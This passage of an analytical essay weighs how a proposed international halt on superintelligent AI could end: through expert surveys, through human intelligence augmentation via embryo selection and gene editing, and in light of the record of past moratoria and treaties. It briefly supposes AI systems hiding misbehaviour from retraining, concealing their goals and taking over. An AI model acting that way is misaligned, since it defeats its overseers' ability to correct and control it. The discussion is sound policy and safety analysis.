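Experts disagree a great deal about how dangerous ASI would be. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That same year, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation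 at 10% to 25%.

The survey's answers are three years old, and AI has changed enormously since. The questions were also about advanced AI in general, but officials deciding whether to end a halt would need to ask about a specific system, including how it would be built and under what safeguards. Experts could think, without contradicting themselves, that ASI is extremely dangerous in general and that one proposed design is safe.

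The officials would then have to decide how to combine the answers. If 90 out of 100 experts put the risk from a design at 0.1% and the other ten put it at 50%, the median estimate would be 0.1%, which sounds like a consensus that the design is fairly safe, but the average would be about 5%, which sounds like a reason to keep waiting. The officials couldn't tell from either figure whether the ten had found a mistake that the others missed. Before ending a halt, it would be worth finding out why the experts disagreed and whether an experiment could settle it.

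Requiring all experts to agree would give each one a veto, and some researchers believe that aligning an ASI is impossible. But a simple majority would be a weak standard for an irreversible decision.

The result would also depend heavily on whom the officials asked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Company researchers know the most about advanced systems but may have a financial or career stake in the answer. Many people at the conferences have never worked on alignment. Alignment specialists have thought about it the longest, but many chose the field because they were already worried.

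Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, has mentioned an attempt to survey the thinkers he and his colleagues most respect about how much extra time would improve the chance of solving alignment. Such a survey is a sensible way for a small group to inform its own plans, but China and the United States would each be unlikely to accept a list of respected thinkers drawn up in the other country.

The pool of experts would change during a halt as people who had wanted to build ASI left for other work. A growing consensus could therefore come from new evidence or just from changes in who the experts are. Surveying the same people repeatedly and asking what had changed their minds would help distinguish these causes.

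A poll of experts would be more informative if it gave more weight to those who had done well at preregistered predictions, because their judgement would have been tested. This would also connect MIRI's two scientific conditions, since the field's record of predictions would help show whose opinion to trust. But those predictions would all be about systems weaker than an ASI, and an expert who got every one right could still be wrong about the first system able to take over.

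MIRI's writing gives a reason to distrust any consensus among today's researchers. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that people aren't intelligent enough for their belief that they've solved alignment to be strong evidence that they're right. It compares them to alchemists, who were "reliably fooled" into thinking they were close to turning lead into gold. Scientists often hold on to favourite theories until repeated failures force them to stop, and with ASI the first failure could kill everyone. On this view, a field that was confidently wrong could meet Scher and colleagues' condition about consensus. The website suggests making the researchers smarter.

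## Could human intelligence augmentation provide the way out?

Yudkowsky and Soares think people could in principle learn to tell a real alignment solution from one that only looks right. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that knowing how to turn lead into gold should feel different from wrongly believing you know. They hope human intelligence augmentation might produce researchers who could tell the difference.

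Yudkowsky and Soares's example of this kind of thinking is general relativity, which Albert Einstein worked out from a few small clues, decades before anyone could check it against clocks on satellites. They guess that people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and correct for it. These people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident.

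Einstein's career also shows how much improvement this would take. He spent roughly his last three decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked, so even he couldn't reliably tell a good idea from a merely promising one.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer augmenting humans to relying on AIs because somewhat smarter people would still have human brains and emotions. Their call for collaborators, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, describes humans as "pre-aligned". Augmented researchers would only have to be smart enough to design a safe ASI, not superintelligent themselves.

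MIRI considers augmentation the most promising of the several options it knows of, but finds it "very uncertain" whether it would work. It says it isn't expert in biotechnology and asks people who are to get in touch. Even if augmented researchers never solve alignment, MIRI thinks smarter people might write better treaties, and might speed up medicine enough that fewer people would want to hurry toward ASI.

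They invite people who reject augmentation to support the halt anyway and to argue about augmentation once the immediate danger has passed. They think the halt has to come first because they expect that even a large group of augmented researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment, and so couldn't win a race against companies building ASI without solving it.

### What embryo selection can do now

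Companies already sell one form of augmentation, embryo selection. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes Herasight, a company that screens embryos for IQ as well as height, longevity and health risks. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) name three other companies that offer some kind of polygenic selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid and Nucleus.

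A short formula gives the approximate average gain in IQ over picking an embryo at random:

gain = E × 15 × √(R² / 2)

Here E is the expected highest value among n random draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations, which is 1.54 for ten embryos. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains in the general population, and the formula halves it because siblings have half the genetic variance of the population. If the score explains 5% of the variation, choosing from ten embryos gains about 3.6 points. If it explains 10%, the gain is about 5.2 points.

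| Embryos to choose from | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 8.4 points | 11.9 points |
| 1,000 | 7.7 points | 10.9 points | 15.4 points |

Extra embryos help surprisingly little. A couple with 1,000 embryos would gain only about twice as much as a couple with ten.

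Published estimates are close to these figures. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk et al., 2019) used the DNA of 919 young Greek men to simulate the embryos that random pairs of parents might produce. The study's genetic score explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ, and choosing from ten embryos gained an estimated 3 points or so, compared with 3.4 from the formula. Choosing from five embryos, which is typical for a round of IVF, gained about 2.5.

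These are averages, and an individual child could turn out very differently. In one of their examples, a more accurate score raises the expected IQ of a couple's child from 100 to 106, but the child still has about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100.

Couples also lose embryos during IVF. Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, modelled two groups of real IVF patients, allowing for abnormal embryos, damage from freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage. With the scores available in 2016, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

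Scores have improved since then, but experts disagree about how much more they can improve. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, uses studies of siblings to estimate that even the best possible score of the current type would explain about 14% of the variation. Selecting among ten embryos with that score would gain 6 IQ points. For comparison, when a person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the two results differ by about 8 points on average.

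Herasight is more optimistic and estimates a gain of six points from only five embryos, according to Scott Alexander's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. By the formula above, its score would have to explain about 24% of the variation, far more than Gusev thinks possible. Part of this gap may arise because large genetic studies often use intelligence tests that take only a few minutes, and the errors in those tests make a genetic score look less accurate than it is. Correcting for these errors raises the estimate, but nobody has yet checked the corrected estimate by testing the IQ of children whose parents selected them this way.

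Some specialists advise against routine polygenic screening even for disease. A September 2026 study of breast cancer scores, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, warns that the scores work less well within families and that nobody has established the long-term effects on children's health.

Even if Herasight is right, a gain of six IQ points is less than half a standard deviation. Many parents might want that for their child, but it wouldn't produce anyone smarter than Einstein.

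### Methods that might go much further

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI, now works on augmentation and writes online as TsviBT. His survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of 205. He estimates that about one person in a trillion would reach this level naturally, so probably nobody alive has.

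Benson-Tilsen thinks the methods most likely to succeed change the genome before conception or very early in development. One method is repeated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and choose again. Each round might take months, whereas ordinary breeding takes a generation. He estimates that a variant of this technique could add about 50 IQ points if it used a score that explains a little over a tenth of the variation in IQ.

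That would be an enormous change, but less than half of his goal. A child of average parents would have an IQ of about 150, and many people that smart already work on AI. To get near 205, scientists would need better scores, more rounds of selection, or parents who were already exceptional.

The estimate also assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed. The AI researcher Beren Millidge accepts that the potential gains are vast, but warns that data from ordinary people may be a poor guide to such extreme cases. Variants that each do a little good might do harm in combination, and nobody would know until the children grew up.

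Scientists can't yet do the repeated selection. As of late 2025, according to Millidge, they had made working eggs and sperm from other cells in mice but not in humans. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle is reproducing the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. Natural eggs and sperm carry the marks an embryo needs to develop, but scientists don't fully understand how to recreate them in lab-made cells.

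Another method is germline editing, which changes DNA in an embryo, or in the cells that become eggs and sperm, so that every cell of the child carries the change. A tool called CRISPR can already make single edits. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so scientists would have to make many edits in one genome without damaging the rest, and Millidge says they can't yet do this reliably. After editing, they could use selection to discard embryos with errors.

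Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that the gain would be at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, because many of the relevant genes act during childhood. Adding 45 points to an already brilliant person's IQ would be extremely useful to MIRI. But doctors would have to edit a large share of the brain's cells, and the editing tools can damage DNA.

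Brain implants seem further away. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a major improvement in problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Electrodes also tend to kill the neurons around them. Even if an implant had enough connections, nobody knows what program a computer could run to help a person think more creatively. Benson-Tilsen finds it more promising to connect parts of one brain, or two people's brains, because neurons already work with other neurons.

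Brain emulation would copy a person's brain into software, which could run faster than the original. Benson-Tilsen considers it the riskiest of these methods. Scientists know little about the slower processes in neurons that matter for thinking, so they would fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. The copy might then have different values from the original. A partial success could also show people how to build a dangerous AI. A halt would presumably have to cover emulation research, which would rule out emulation as a way to end the halt.

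The other methods could continue during a halt, and MIRI's draft permits specialised AI that might speed up the biological research. A lack of funding is the more immediate problem, although in *SFF's HSEE grant round* Benson-Tilsen hopes that a 2026 grant round from the Survival and Flourishing Fund will support some of the work.

### How long would it take?

Benson-Tilsen and Millidge disagree a lot about when the technology could be ready. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen estimates that a project with $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic augmentation technically possible within 5 or 10 years. Millidge expects it to take 15 to 30 years.

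Much of this gap exists because Millidge and MIRI have different projects in mind. Millidge is thinking of millions of augmented children each year, which would require artificial wombs as well as lab-made eggs. MIRI needs only a research community. At Millidge's rough cost of $100,000 per child, 10,000 children would cost $1 billion, and surrogate mothers could carry them.

The children would then need about 25 years to grow up and train. Benson-Tilsen thinks 15 to 20 years might be enough, since von Neumann was making important contributions to mathematics by about age 20. But alignment researchers would have to learn an existing field first, and it would be a mistake to plan on all of them being as precocious as von Neumann.

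The table assumes that a halt and a serious augmentation programme both begin in 2027.

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| The method works and the first children are born | 5 years (2032) | 30 years (2057) |
| They grow up and train | 25 years (2057) | 25 years (2082) |
| They solve alignment | 5 years (2062) | 20 years (2102) |

The halt would last 35 years in the fast case and 75 in the slow case. Both cases assume that augmentation works and that alignment is solvable, so neither is the worst case. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, about 58% of the people alive at the start would die before the halt ended in the fast case, and about 85% in the slow case.

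Safety testing could make even the fast case much longer. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's list expected scientists to wait for a lightly modified generation to reach adulthood before making larger changes. If the wait added 20 years, the fast case would end in 2082. Skipping the test would mean giving thousands of children genomes unlike any before, with no evidence about their health or personalities as adults.

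An effective treatment for adults could remove most of the delay. If doctors could safely raise existing researchers' ability by 30 points in the 2040s, those researchers could start work almost immediately. This might justify spending more on adult methods than their chances of success alone would suggest.

MIRI's chief executive guessed that a treaty might work for 10 or 20 years, but the halt would have to last much longer than that. Benson-Tilsen accepts that stopping or slowing AI is the top priority. But in *New cause area* (2026), he argues that a halt still needs a way out in the long run, and that getting one in 40 years instead of 50 might cut the risk of extinction by about a percentage point. That is a reasonable argument for starting the research early, but it gives little reason to do so to people who expect the halt to fail within 20 years.

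### Would smarter people be easier to trust than AIs?

Millidge mainly objects that augmentation would only replace one alignment problem with a harder one. Humans can be selfish, hungry for status and willing to betray each other, and power often makes them worse. Intelligent sociopaths are good at pretending to be trustworthy. If augmented people came to run science and the economy, everyone else would depend on their goodwill, much as they would on an ASI's.

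Millidge thinks researchers have far more control over an AI than over an augmented person. They choose the AI's training data, can read much of its written reasoning, and can pause it, copy it, return it to an earlier version or retrain it. None of this is possible with a person, and an experiment on how genes affect character takes about 20 years. Researchers would also have to get the result right for every individual, whereas they could align one AI and copy it. Millidge asks what society would do if a tenth of its new geniuses turned out to be sociopaths planning a takeover, since it couldn't decently execute them or imprison them for life.

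He concludes that if people can't align AIs that they design and control, they have "no hope" of aligning augmented humans.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because it takes humans as they are but assumes AIs that researchers fully understand. Today's developers can't say what goals their training has produced, and retraining an AI that misbehaves may just teach it to hide the misbehaviour. Returning to an earlier version is also useless once an AI has taken over.

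*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, argues that an entity's values depend on how it is made, so a slightly modified human raised in a human society will probably have fairly ordinary human values, such as the view that killing or robbing people is very wrong. An AI would differ far more from anyone whose values people have experience with. Changes in humans would also come slowly enough for parents, schools and governments to respond, and skull size and the supply of useful genetic variants would limit how far the changes went.

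This argument is persuasive for people a little smarter than Einstein. It is weaker for people seven standard deviations above average, since nobody knows what they would be like, and weaker still for the superhuman population that worries Millidge. MIRI wants modest steps, which makes its plan safer but less likely to produce researchers who can solve alignment.

Millidge counts it as an advantage of AI that developers only have to get one system right and can then copy it. A commenter on the reply counters that any error in that system would be in every copy. If 1% of augmented people were psychopaths, the commenter argues, the other 99% could deal with them, and even the psychopaths would want a safe ASI because an unsafe one would kill them too. That seems right for a minority of ordinary criminals, but a psychopath might prefer an ASI that obeyed only him, and he could hide this goal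 from colleagues just as an AI could.

Millidge also doubts that humans have any special access to human values. He thinks people learn their morals mostly from culture and language, which AIs learn from too, and that language models already understand morality well. But an AI can understand what people value without caring about it, so it would still need to be aligned.

### A trusted team or a technology for everyone

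*Why would making humans smarter help?* concedes that people could reasonably worry about a power grab by an augmented elite. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger would be manageable if the researchers were visibly altruistic from the start, became smarter only slowly, and worked in an institution with good incentives.

Genetic methods start with embryos, and it isn't clear how anyone could choose altruistic researchers before they were born. Adults whose behaviour was already known could volunteer for a treatment, but parents or governments using genetic methods would have to hope that enough of the children grew up kind and interested in alignment. Some might prefer other work, and it would be wrong to force them into alignment research. A programme that needed 1,000 researchers might therefore have to begin with many more children.

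Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be open to everyone. He thinks reserving it for people judged morally good would be impractical and hard to defend. Open access would make it harder for one small group to seize power, but many augmented people would then choose to work on making AI more capable.

This would be a particular problem for a halt. In his list of possible harms, Benson-Tilsen expects augmentation to speed up theoretical research that people can do with ordinary computers more than research that needs huge data centres. Theoretical research depends on difficult ideas, and governments would have trouble regulating it. A more efficient way to train AI could make the treaty's computation limits useless. Alignment might benefit less, since researchers can't easily test their ideas and the work depends more on patience, humility and judgement. He compares raising IQ without raising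 wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

Not all of these are his settled views, since he set out to find every serious argument against his own position. His defence, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, begins with a "reversal test": few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably help. This is some reason for optimism, but more intelligence could be good in the long run and still be dangerous during a halt that depends on nobody making certain discoveries.

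Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes usually require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can injure a patient, but a surgeon has to know exactly where to cut. Researchers trying to build a powerful AI can learn from many failed attempts, while those trying to align an ASI may get only one. More intelligence should therefore help alignment more than it helps careless development. This is his best argument, but it conflicts with his worry that AI capabilities research would make better use of extra brainpower. He could be right about both, in which case the result would depend on whether the halt gave alignment researchers enough time.

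Benson-Tilsen's remaining hope is that smarter people would see the danger more clearly and refuse to build ASI. The evidence so far isn't encouraging. A commenter on his list pointed out that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. Many very intelligent people are trying to build ASI. He replied to the commenter that he was still thinking this through, but he expected to conclude that augmentation would be very valuable anyway.

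### Laws and unequal access

Most countries with rules on germline editing prohibit using it to start a pregnancy. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited human embryos a specific crime. In the United States, Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of the technique.

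The American and Chinese governments would also run MIRI's halt. They would have to enforce it while lifting their own editing bans, or let a smaller country do the work. The comments on Benson-Tilsen's list mention Singapore and Costa Rica as possible locations. Working there would avoid the American and Chinese bans, but a programme to create geniuses in one small country might alarm other countries. Repeated selection might fall outside some editing bans because it doesn't involve editing DNA, but it would probably prompt new bans.

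Public opinion might not always be an obstacle. Benson-Tilsen's rough impression is that 45% of people support genetic methods for preventing disease and 30% support them for raising intelligence. A government that believed augmentation was the only safe way to end a halt would have a much stronger argument for it than the companies selling it today.

But strong arguments of this kind should also make people cautious. In the early twentieth century, governments sterilised many thousands of people, believing this would improve the population. Some commenters on Benson-Tilsen's proposal objected to discussing the subject at all because of this history. Benson-Tilsen opposes any policy that pays or pressures people to have children or not to have them, and wants parents to make the choice. A state programme to produce alignment researchers would be hard to keep within those limits, and the children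 couldn't consent to it.

Unequal access could cause harm even without coercion. Martschenko and Trejo recall the film *Gattaca*, in which society is divided into genetic haves and have-nots. Another commenter predicts that if Bulgaria adopted genetic augmentation and Romania banned it, Bulgarians would come to see Romanians as inferior and treat them accordingly. Benson-Tilsen replies that there would be no clear dividing line, because families would use the technology to different degrees and ordinary variation would remain large. He also wants the technology to be cheap and widely available.

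His reply works well for a technology that spreads slowly and adds a few points at a time, but not for MIRI's purpose. MIRI's plan requires some people to be far smarter than anyone else before most families could have access, so it would deliberately include inequality for at least one generation.

### Who would decide that the augmented researchers were right?

Suppose the programme succeeds, and in 2062 a thousand augmented researchers announce that they have solved alignment. The officials deciding whether to end the halt would mostly be people of ordinary intelligence, and they might not understand the solution. They would have to judge whether to believe people much smarter than themselves, just as officials under Plan A would have to judge whether to believe AIs.

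They would have some advantages over those officials. They could examine decades of the researchers' lives, and would have reason to expect the researchers to have familiar human motives. They could also check the researchers' judgement against a record of predictions. If the researchers had published thousands of predictions about difficult experiments and been right 99% of the time when they said they were 99% sure, they would have shown the kind of self-knowledge that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. Their agreement would then be much better evidence than a consensus of today's experts. But those predictions wouldn't test their judgement about an ASI, and they might all share a mistake, especially if they had grown up and trained together.

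Governments could make augmentation itself the condition, for example by agreeing to lift the halt once 1,000 researchers had passed a certain test of ability. This would be easy to verify, but it would be a bad rule. Augmentation is only a means of solving alignment, and the rule would let people build ASI even if no one had solved it.

The researchers might also disagree, or conclude that alignment would take another century. Some might decide that nobody should ever build ASI. If the researchers were as good at recognising false solutions as MIRI hopes, they might reject every proposal they examined. Officials who had waited 35 years for their help would then have a better reason than before to keep the halt in place.

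## Would the halt become permanent or fall apart?

The augmentation route would need a halt of 35 to 75 years. Critics who fear a permanent ban expect its institutions to survive that long and then refuse to close. Plan A expects an international deal to break down much sooner. Both predictions could come true, because an organisation can keep its staff and rules long after it has stopped controlling anything.

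### How an institution could outlive its purpose

The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would need a large staff of inspectors and technical specialists. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has about 2,500 staff. The CTB employees' careers and budgets would depend on the halt. They could also resist ending it out of sincere concern, because someone who has spent 15 years looking for signs of dangerous AI will probably take the danger more seriously than an outsider would, and people who doubted the danger from the start would be unlikely to apply.

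Outsiders would also have trouble arguing with them. The CTB would keep most detailed test results secret, and its staff would soon know more than anyone else about what models could do within the limits. Independent scientists who thought the limits were too strict would have to make their case without most of those results. This would matter less for the American and Chinese governments, which would have their own inspectors.

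An organisation that has finished its job can also look for another. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio, switched to birth defects after the polio vaccine succeeded in the 1950s, and still exists. The CTB could take up unemployment or concentration of power, since Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might want progress on both before they lift the restrictions. That might be a good use of its staff, but it would be a problem if the new work became a reason to keep the old restrictions.

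The CTB's staff wouldn't get a vote, though, so the two governments could agree to end the halt over the CTB's objections. Sometimes a regulator even helps to abolish itself. The US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled airline fares and routes for four decades, but in the late 1970s its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, pushed for deregulation. Congress agreed, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The CTB would have the most influence when one government was undecided, because a single refusal keeps the restrictions in place.

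### How long do organisations last?

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that of 175 organisations in the American federal government in 1923, 148 (85%) still existed in 1973. The federal organisations had disappeared at roughly half the rate at which American businesses failed.

Kaufman's method missed many abolished agencies. For example, one created in 1935 and abolished in 1946 would not appear in his count. David Lewis corrected this in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following more than 400 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 62% of which no longer existed by 1997. Agencies were more likely to be abolished when their creators' political opponents came to power. Lewis's figure is probably the better guide to a new body like the CTB, since Kaufman's organisations had already survived long enough to exist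 in 1923.

International organisations are a closer comparison. In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2015, and found that about 39% no longer existed. Survival may not mean much, though. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray examined 70 international economic organisations and found that about 52% were still doing their jobs and 10% were dead. The remaining 38% were what Gray calls zombies, which still operated but made little progress towards the goals their members had set.

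A zombie halt would be particularly bad. Once better algorithms made the limits easy to evade, the halt would mainly restrain law-abiding developers, whom the world has the least reason to fear.

None of these studies measures how long a prohibition lasts. An organisation can survive after its members drop a rule, and when an organisation closes, another can take over its rules. Most of the organisations, such as regional trade bodies, also required much less of their members than a halt would require of a superpower, which would have to give up what might be the most powerful technology ever invented.

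### Three temporary moratoria

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling starting in the 1985–86 season. The decision required the commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to consider new catch limits. Its scientists then developed a procedure for calculating a safe catch from estimates of whale numbers and records of past catches. They tested the procedure on simulated whale populations to check that it would protect whales even if the estimates were badly wrong.

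In 1993, the Commission declined to adopt the procedure, and the chairman of its scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the procedure a year later but wanted an inspection system before using it. Negotiations over that system stalled in the 2000s, and the moratorium stayed in place.

The whaling moratorium is the closest precedent for what MIRI's critics fear. The experts solved the technical problem, and governments then asked for something else. By then many of those governments thought killing whales was wrong however many there were, and setting new catch limits takes a three-quarters majority. Those governments would call the moratorium a success, and several whale populations have recovered.

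The moratorium on commercial whaling never bound every country. Norway had formally objected to it, so it was exempt and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan spent three decades trying to get the ban lifted, then left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. If a ban seems impossible to lift, a dissatisfied member has little choice but to leave, so a ban can fall apart because it has become entrenched. One major power leaving to build ASI would probably end a halt, whereas whales can survive limited hunting by a few countries.

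The 1974 pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments ended much faster. Scientists proposed it in July, and the Asilomar conference ended most of it the following February. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen. The committee that advised on those guidelines outlasted the pause by decades without prolonging the ban. It took up gene therapy in the 1980s, and in 2019 the NIH renamed it and widened its remit in biotechnology.

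The third example is gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses and asked an advisory board to study the risks. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a process for reviewing proposed experiments one at a time.

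That didn't settle the argument, which grew much fiercer after the COVID-19 pandemic. The White House announced a broader oversight policy in May 2024. A year later, just as that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had. His order revived, in another form, the three-year pause that had ended seven years earlier. The deadline passed without a new policy.

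The people who stopped the DNA experiments could largely decide for themselves when to resume, and a single government controlled the gain-of-function funding. The whaling moratorium is the best guide to the voting problem because, as with MIRI's halt, it needed agreement between governments that wanted different things. But it is a poor guide to the pressure those governments would face, since few countries lost much money by giving up whaling. Governments that believed they could safely build ASI would be giving up cures for diseases and enormous economic growth, so they would have much stronger reasons to reach an agreement or to leave.

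### Why a deal might collapse

The recent record of arms control is discouraging. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) describes how the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated many of their agreements over the past 20 years. Some strategists had come to see the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as too restrictive. The United States left the first in 2002 and the second in 2019, after each had lasted about 30 years. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the executive branch deemed them no longer in the national security interest. New START lasted 15 years, ending on 5 February 2026.

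*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's conclusion that "treaties can't last forever". If the race to superintelligence is going to resume, the project would rather it resumed early under good conditions than later in chaos. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he says "barely made it two years". Good verification wasn't enough to preserve the deal. The United States pulled out in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear commitments.

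Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A overlooks a limit of monitoring, which can show whether a country is breaking its promises but can't give it a reason to keep them as its leaders, technology and relative power change. The American and Chinese governments might both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should keep the lead. Washington would be unhappy with a deal that let China catch up, and Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

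The halt MIRI proposes has the same problem. Scher and colleagues list giving up America's technological lead as a drawback of their agreement, and every new president would have to decide whether the agreement was still worth giving up that lead. They also admit that the agreement might fail because of countries that don't join or secret state-backed projects in member countries.

Some treaties last for decades. The Antarctic Treaty has been in force since 1961 and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons since 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but the Soviet Union, one of its three depositaries, went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. Unlike MIRI's treaty, the convention had no inspectors, but it still shows that a superpower can break a ban for well over a decade while the ban formally stays in force.

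Inspections would make a secret AI project harder but, according to Plan A, not impossible. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. The author puts the overall risk of a secret project overtaking the deal, or being on track to, at around 20%, but thinks the deal itself breaking down is a bigger and more neglected danger.

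### The odds of lasting for decades

Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote Plan A, estimates a 35–40% chance that an international slowdown or pause would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years. His estimate has wide error bars, and he expects dissolution and impairment to contribute about equally to it.

If a deal's chance of surviving each five-year period intact stayed at 60–65%, its chance of surviving intact would be 13–18% over 20 years (0.60⁴ to 0.65⁴) and 5–8% over 30 years (0.60⁶ to 0.65⁶).

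But the AI Futures Project doesn't seem to expect a constant risk. Friedman reports that it puts the chance of decline within ten years at roughly 48%, while a constant rate would give 58–64%. For the five-year and ten-year estimates to be consistent, a deal that had survived its first five years would need to have only a 13–20% chance of declining in the next five. The last column of the table assumes that the risk then stays at that lower level.

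| Years since the deal began | Chance it is intact, constant risk | Chance it is intact, lower risk after year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60–65% | 60–65% |
| 10 | 36–42% | 52% |
| 20 | 13–18% | 33–39% |
| 30 | 5–8% | 21–29% |
| 35 | 3–5% | 17–25% |

The last row is the fast case for human augmentation. On either assumption, the halt would probably fail before the augmented researchers had finished.

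Risk could fall over time even if no deal became stronger, because the weakest deals would fail first. Suppose half of all possible deals have a 10% risk of declining every five years, and the other half have a 65% risk. The average risk starts at 37.5%. After five years, most of the weak deals have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is about 25%. Signatories wouldn't know which kind of deal they had, but if it lasted a few years, they could be more confident that it was one of the stronger ones. Risk could also fall as inspectors learned their jobs and governments got used to working with each other.

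There are also reasons to expect the risk of collapse to rise. Chips and algorithms would probably improve, making secret projects easier. The leaders who had been frightened enough to sign would leave office, and their successors might see only the halt's drawbacks. The ABM and INF treaties both survived their early years but ended after about three decades. Much of the risk would also be concentrated in short periods. An American election or a war over Taiwan could damage the halt more in a month than several quiet years would.

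These estimates are calculated from one team's judgements, because there have been too few AI treaties to measure how often they fail. They also concern a deal in general, and Lifland guesses that a shutdown like MIRI's would be less stable than Plan A. He could be wrong, because the United States and China would be unlikely to sign MIRI's treaty unless their leaders were already convinced that ASI could kill everyone, and that belief would give them a strong reason to stay. All the estimates apply only if governments sign something, and Friedman notes that Plan A's authors individually give their plan only a 3–15% chance of happening.

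An impaired deal can survive. Governments might discover a secret data centre, close it and carry on. If impairment never led to dissolution, and the two were equally likely, a constant risk would leave 36–42% of deals undissolved after 20 years. That is much better than the 13–18% that would avoid both, but some of the undissolved deals would exist only in name.

For at least the first few decades, a halt seems more likely to collapse than to become permanent. Permanence is a concern mainly for the minority of halts that survive. It still deserves attention because those halts would have the most determined supporters and the strongest enforcement, which may make them the hardest to end.

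### Why a collapse could leave the world worse off

A failed halt might be worse than none. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an early or badly run pause could use up the political support for a second attempt and waste a cautious developer's lead over its rivals. The author still thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than nothing, and gives rough odds of a great future: 95% after ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50% after ten years of harsh computing limits with no exceptions for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for safety tests, so under the author's assumptions its odds would fall somewhere between 50% and 95%. MIRI would reject those assumptions, since it thinks Plan A is much more dangerous than the 95% figure implies.

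The damage would also depend on how much computing hardware had accumulated before the halt collapsed. Under Plan A, companies keep building data centres while governments hold back software progress. Tom Davidson of Forethought compares this to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then builds huge structures of dry tinder to study it.

Davidson worries about a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AIs find better ways of making AI, the better AIs find further improvements, and so on. More chips would let more AIs work on this at once and run more experiments. He calculates from the AI Futures Project's figures that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

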